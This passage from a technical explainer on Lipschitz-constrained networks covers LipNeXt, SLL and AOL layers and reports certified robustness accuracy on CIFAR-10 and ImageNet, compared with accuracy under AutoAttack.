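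LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves the length of every input only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps changes its sign. Averaging neighbouring values, by contrast, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but turns an alternating signal such as 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

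Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. With a rotation before and after, this can compute MaxMin. The first rotation maps (a, b) to (a + b, a − b)/√2, the activation takes the absolute value of the second entry, and the second rotation reverses the first. The first entry is then (a + b + |a − b|)/2, which is the larger of a and b, and the second entry is the smaller.

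### Layers with a built-in LipSDP proof

Araujo and colleagues (2023) designed a residual layer, called SLL, that satisfies a LipSDP-type inequality for any choice of weights. It computes

f(x) = x − 2·A·T⁻¹·φ(Aᵀ·x),

where φ has slopes between 0 and 1 (a bias inside φ wouldn't affect the argument). T is diagonal with entries

ti = Σj |AᵀA|ij·qj/qi,

and the qi are positive numbers that training can adjust.

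To see why the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, let the input change by Δx, so that the values going into φ change by a = Aᵀ·Δx, and let its outputs change by s. Expanding the square gives

‖Δf‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4·sᵀ·T⁻¹·a + 4·sᵀ·T⁻¹·AᵀA·T⁻¹·s.

The entries of T are weighted row sums of |AᵀA|, and by the same Gershgorin argument that ECLipsE-GC uses, they are large enough that AᵀA ⪯ T. The last term is therefore at most 4·sᵀ·T⁻¹·s, and so

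‖Δf‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4·sᵀ·T⁻¹·(a − s) ≤ ‖Δx‖².

The second step applies LipSDP's inequality si·(ai − si) ≥ 0 to each neuron, with multipliers proportional to 1/ti. It needs no solver, because the layer's formula already contains valid multipliers.

With A = 1 and ReLU, the layer is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose constant is exactly 1. AutoLip would give 3.

The sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester (2023) also satisfies the LipSDP conditions by construction. AOL, by Prach and Lampert (2022), uses the row sums with all qi = 1 to rescale a linear layer to A·T^(−½). (Hu and colleagues print the exponent as −1, apparently a slip, since A = 0.1 would then become a factor of 10.)

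AOL and SLL layers needn't start out orthogonal, but Hu and colleagues report that in experiments they end up nearly orthogonal. This suggests that training removes much of the slack in the bound, since a nearly orthogonal layer stretches all directions about equally, so misalignment between layers matters little. However, most comparisons of these networks report certified accuracy, not the ratio of the bound to a sampled lower bound.

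### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps in the right class under any perturbation within a given radius. The usual Euclidean radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.65 of a brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale.

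These CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are from Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. The networks in the last two rows also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
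| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, extra data | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but is the best at the largest radius without extra data, so a single number can't rank these networks.

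ImageNet is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, extra data | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
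| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet when neither uses extra data, but only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with extra data. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. Its lead is larger at radius 1.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

An attack can only show that an image is not robust, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the share of images that are robust. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. Lai and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 for a smaller BRONet with a clean accuracy of 81.1%, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for the upper limit.

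| Radius | Certified | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

About 70% of the images have a certificate at 36/255, and about the same share survive the attack at 72/255, so certification loses at most about a factor of two in radius at this level of accuracy. That factor includes slack in the Lipschitz bound and the margin formula, as well as any failure of the attack to find adversarial examples. The same comparison, interpolating between the tested radii, gives a factor of about 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These factors are tiny compared with the 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, although they are ratios of radii rather than of bounds.

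On CIFAR-10, the network misclassifies 18.9% of images without any attack, and AutoAttack at radius 108/255 causes errors on another 18.5%. The certificate proves robustness at that radius for 40.4%. For the remaining 22.2%, the certificate can't prove robustness, but the attack finds no error either. A perfect certification method could therefore raise certified accuracy to at most 62.6%, and any further improvement would need a different network.

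The certificates are much weaker in the maximum norm. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 2/255, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 0.435, slightly more than 108/255, so the larger BRONet's Euclidean certificates cover at most 42.5% of the images against such changes. AutoAttack leaves 68.8% of the images correctly classified, and STAPS, a method that trains for the maximum norm, certifies 62.7%.

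### Where the accuracy cost comes from

An ordinary ResNet50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 57% for the largest LipNeXt. Researchers disagree about whether this gap comes from the Lipschitz constraint itself or from the architectures.

Lai and colleagues blame the constraint, using an argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. If the complexity is small, the margin loss on the training data can't be much lower than the error rate on new data. For networks with Lipschitz constant L, the complexity is at most L/τ times the average length of an input, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero.

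This argument is weak. It limits the training loss only in terms of the error rate on new data, so a network with few errors could still have large margins. The limit on the complexity is also too high to matter. The complexity can't exceed 1, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. But if a CIFAR-10 image's values have a root mean square of 0.5, its length is about 28, which makes the limit about 28 when L and τ both equal 1.

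The experiments by Lai and colleagues are better evidence. No training image reached a margin above 2, even when the loss strongly rewarded larger margins. They therefore designed a loss that stops rewarding a margin once it is large enough, which leaves more of the network's capacity for difficult images. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%.

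Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions, so a constant of 1 doesn't by itself reduce accuracy, though the margins may be tiny. Accuracy falls when the network must also have margins large enough for a useful certificate. With two billion parameters, LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

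Even so, the data may allow much larger margins than current networks achieve. Huster and colleagues derived a radius of 2.29 for 95% of CIFAR-10 images, more than five times 108/255, although this radius comes from a classifier that memorises its examples.

Hu and colleagues see more room for improvement in the architecture. They varied LipNeXt's size on 400 ImageNet classes, with a certification radius of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.8% with 128.

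On small datasets, making a network larger isn't enough to raise its certified accuracy. Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data raises BRONet's certified accuracy at that radius from 42.5% to 54.5% without making the network larger.

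On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy has risen from below 75% to 92.7% under the same kind of constraint, so much of the accuracy lost in earlier work was due to the architecture and the amount of data. This is less clear on ImageNet, where doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1.
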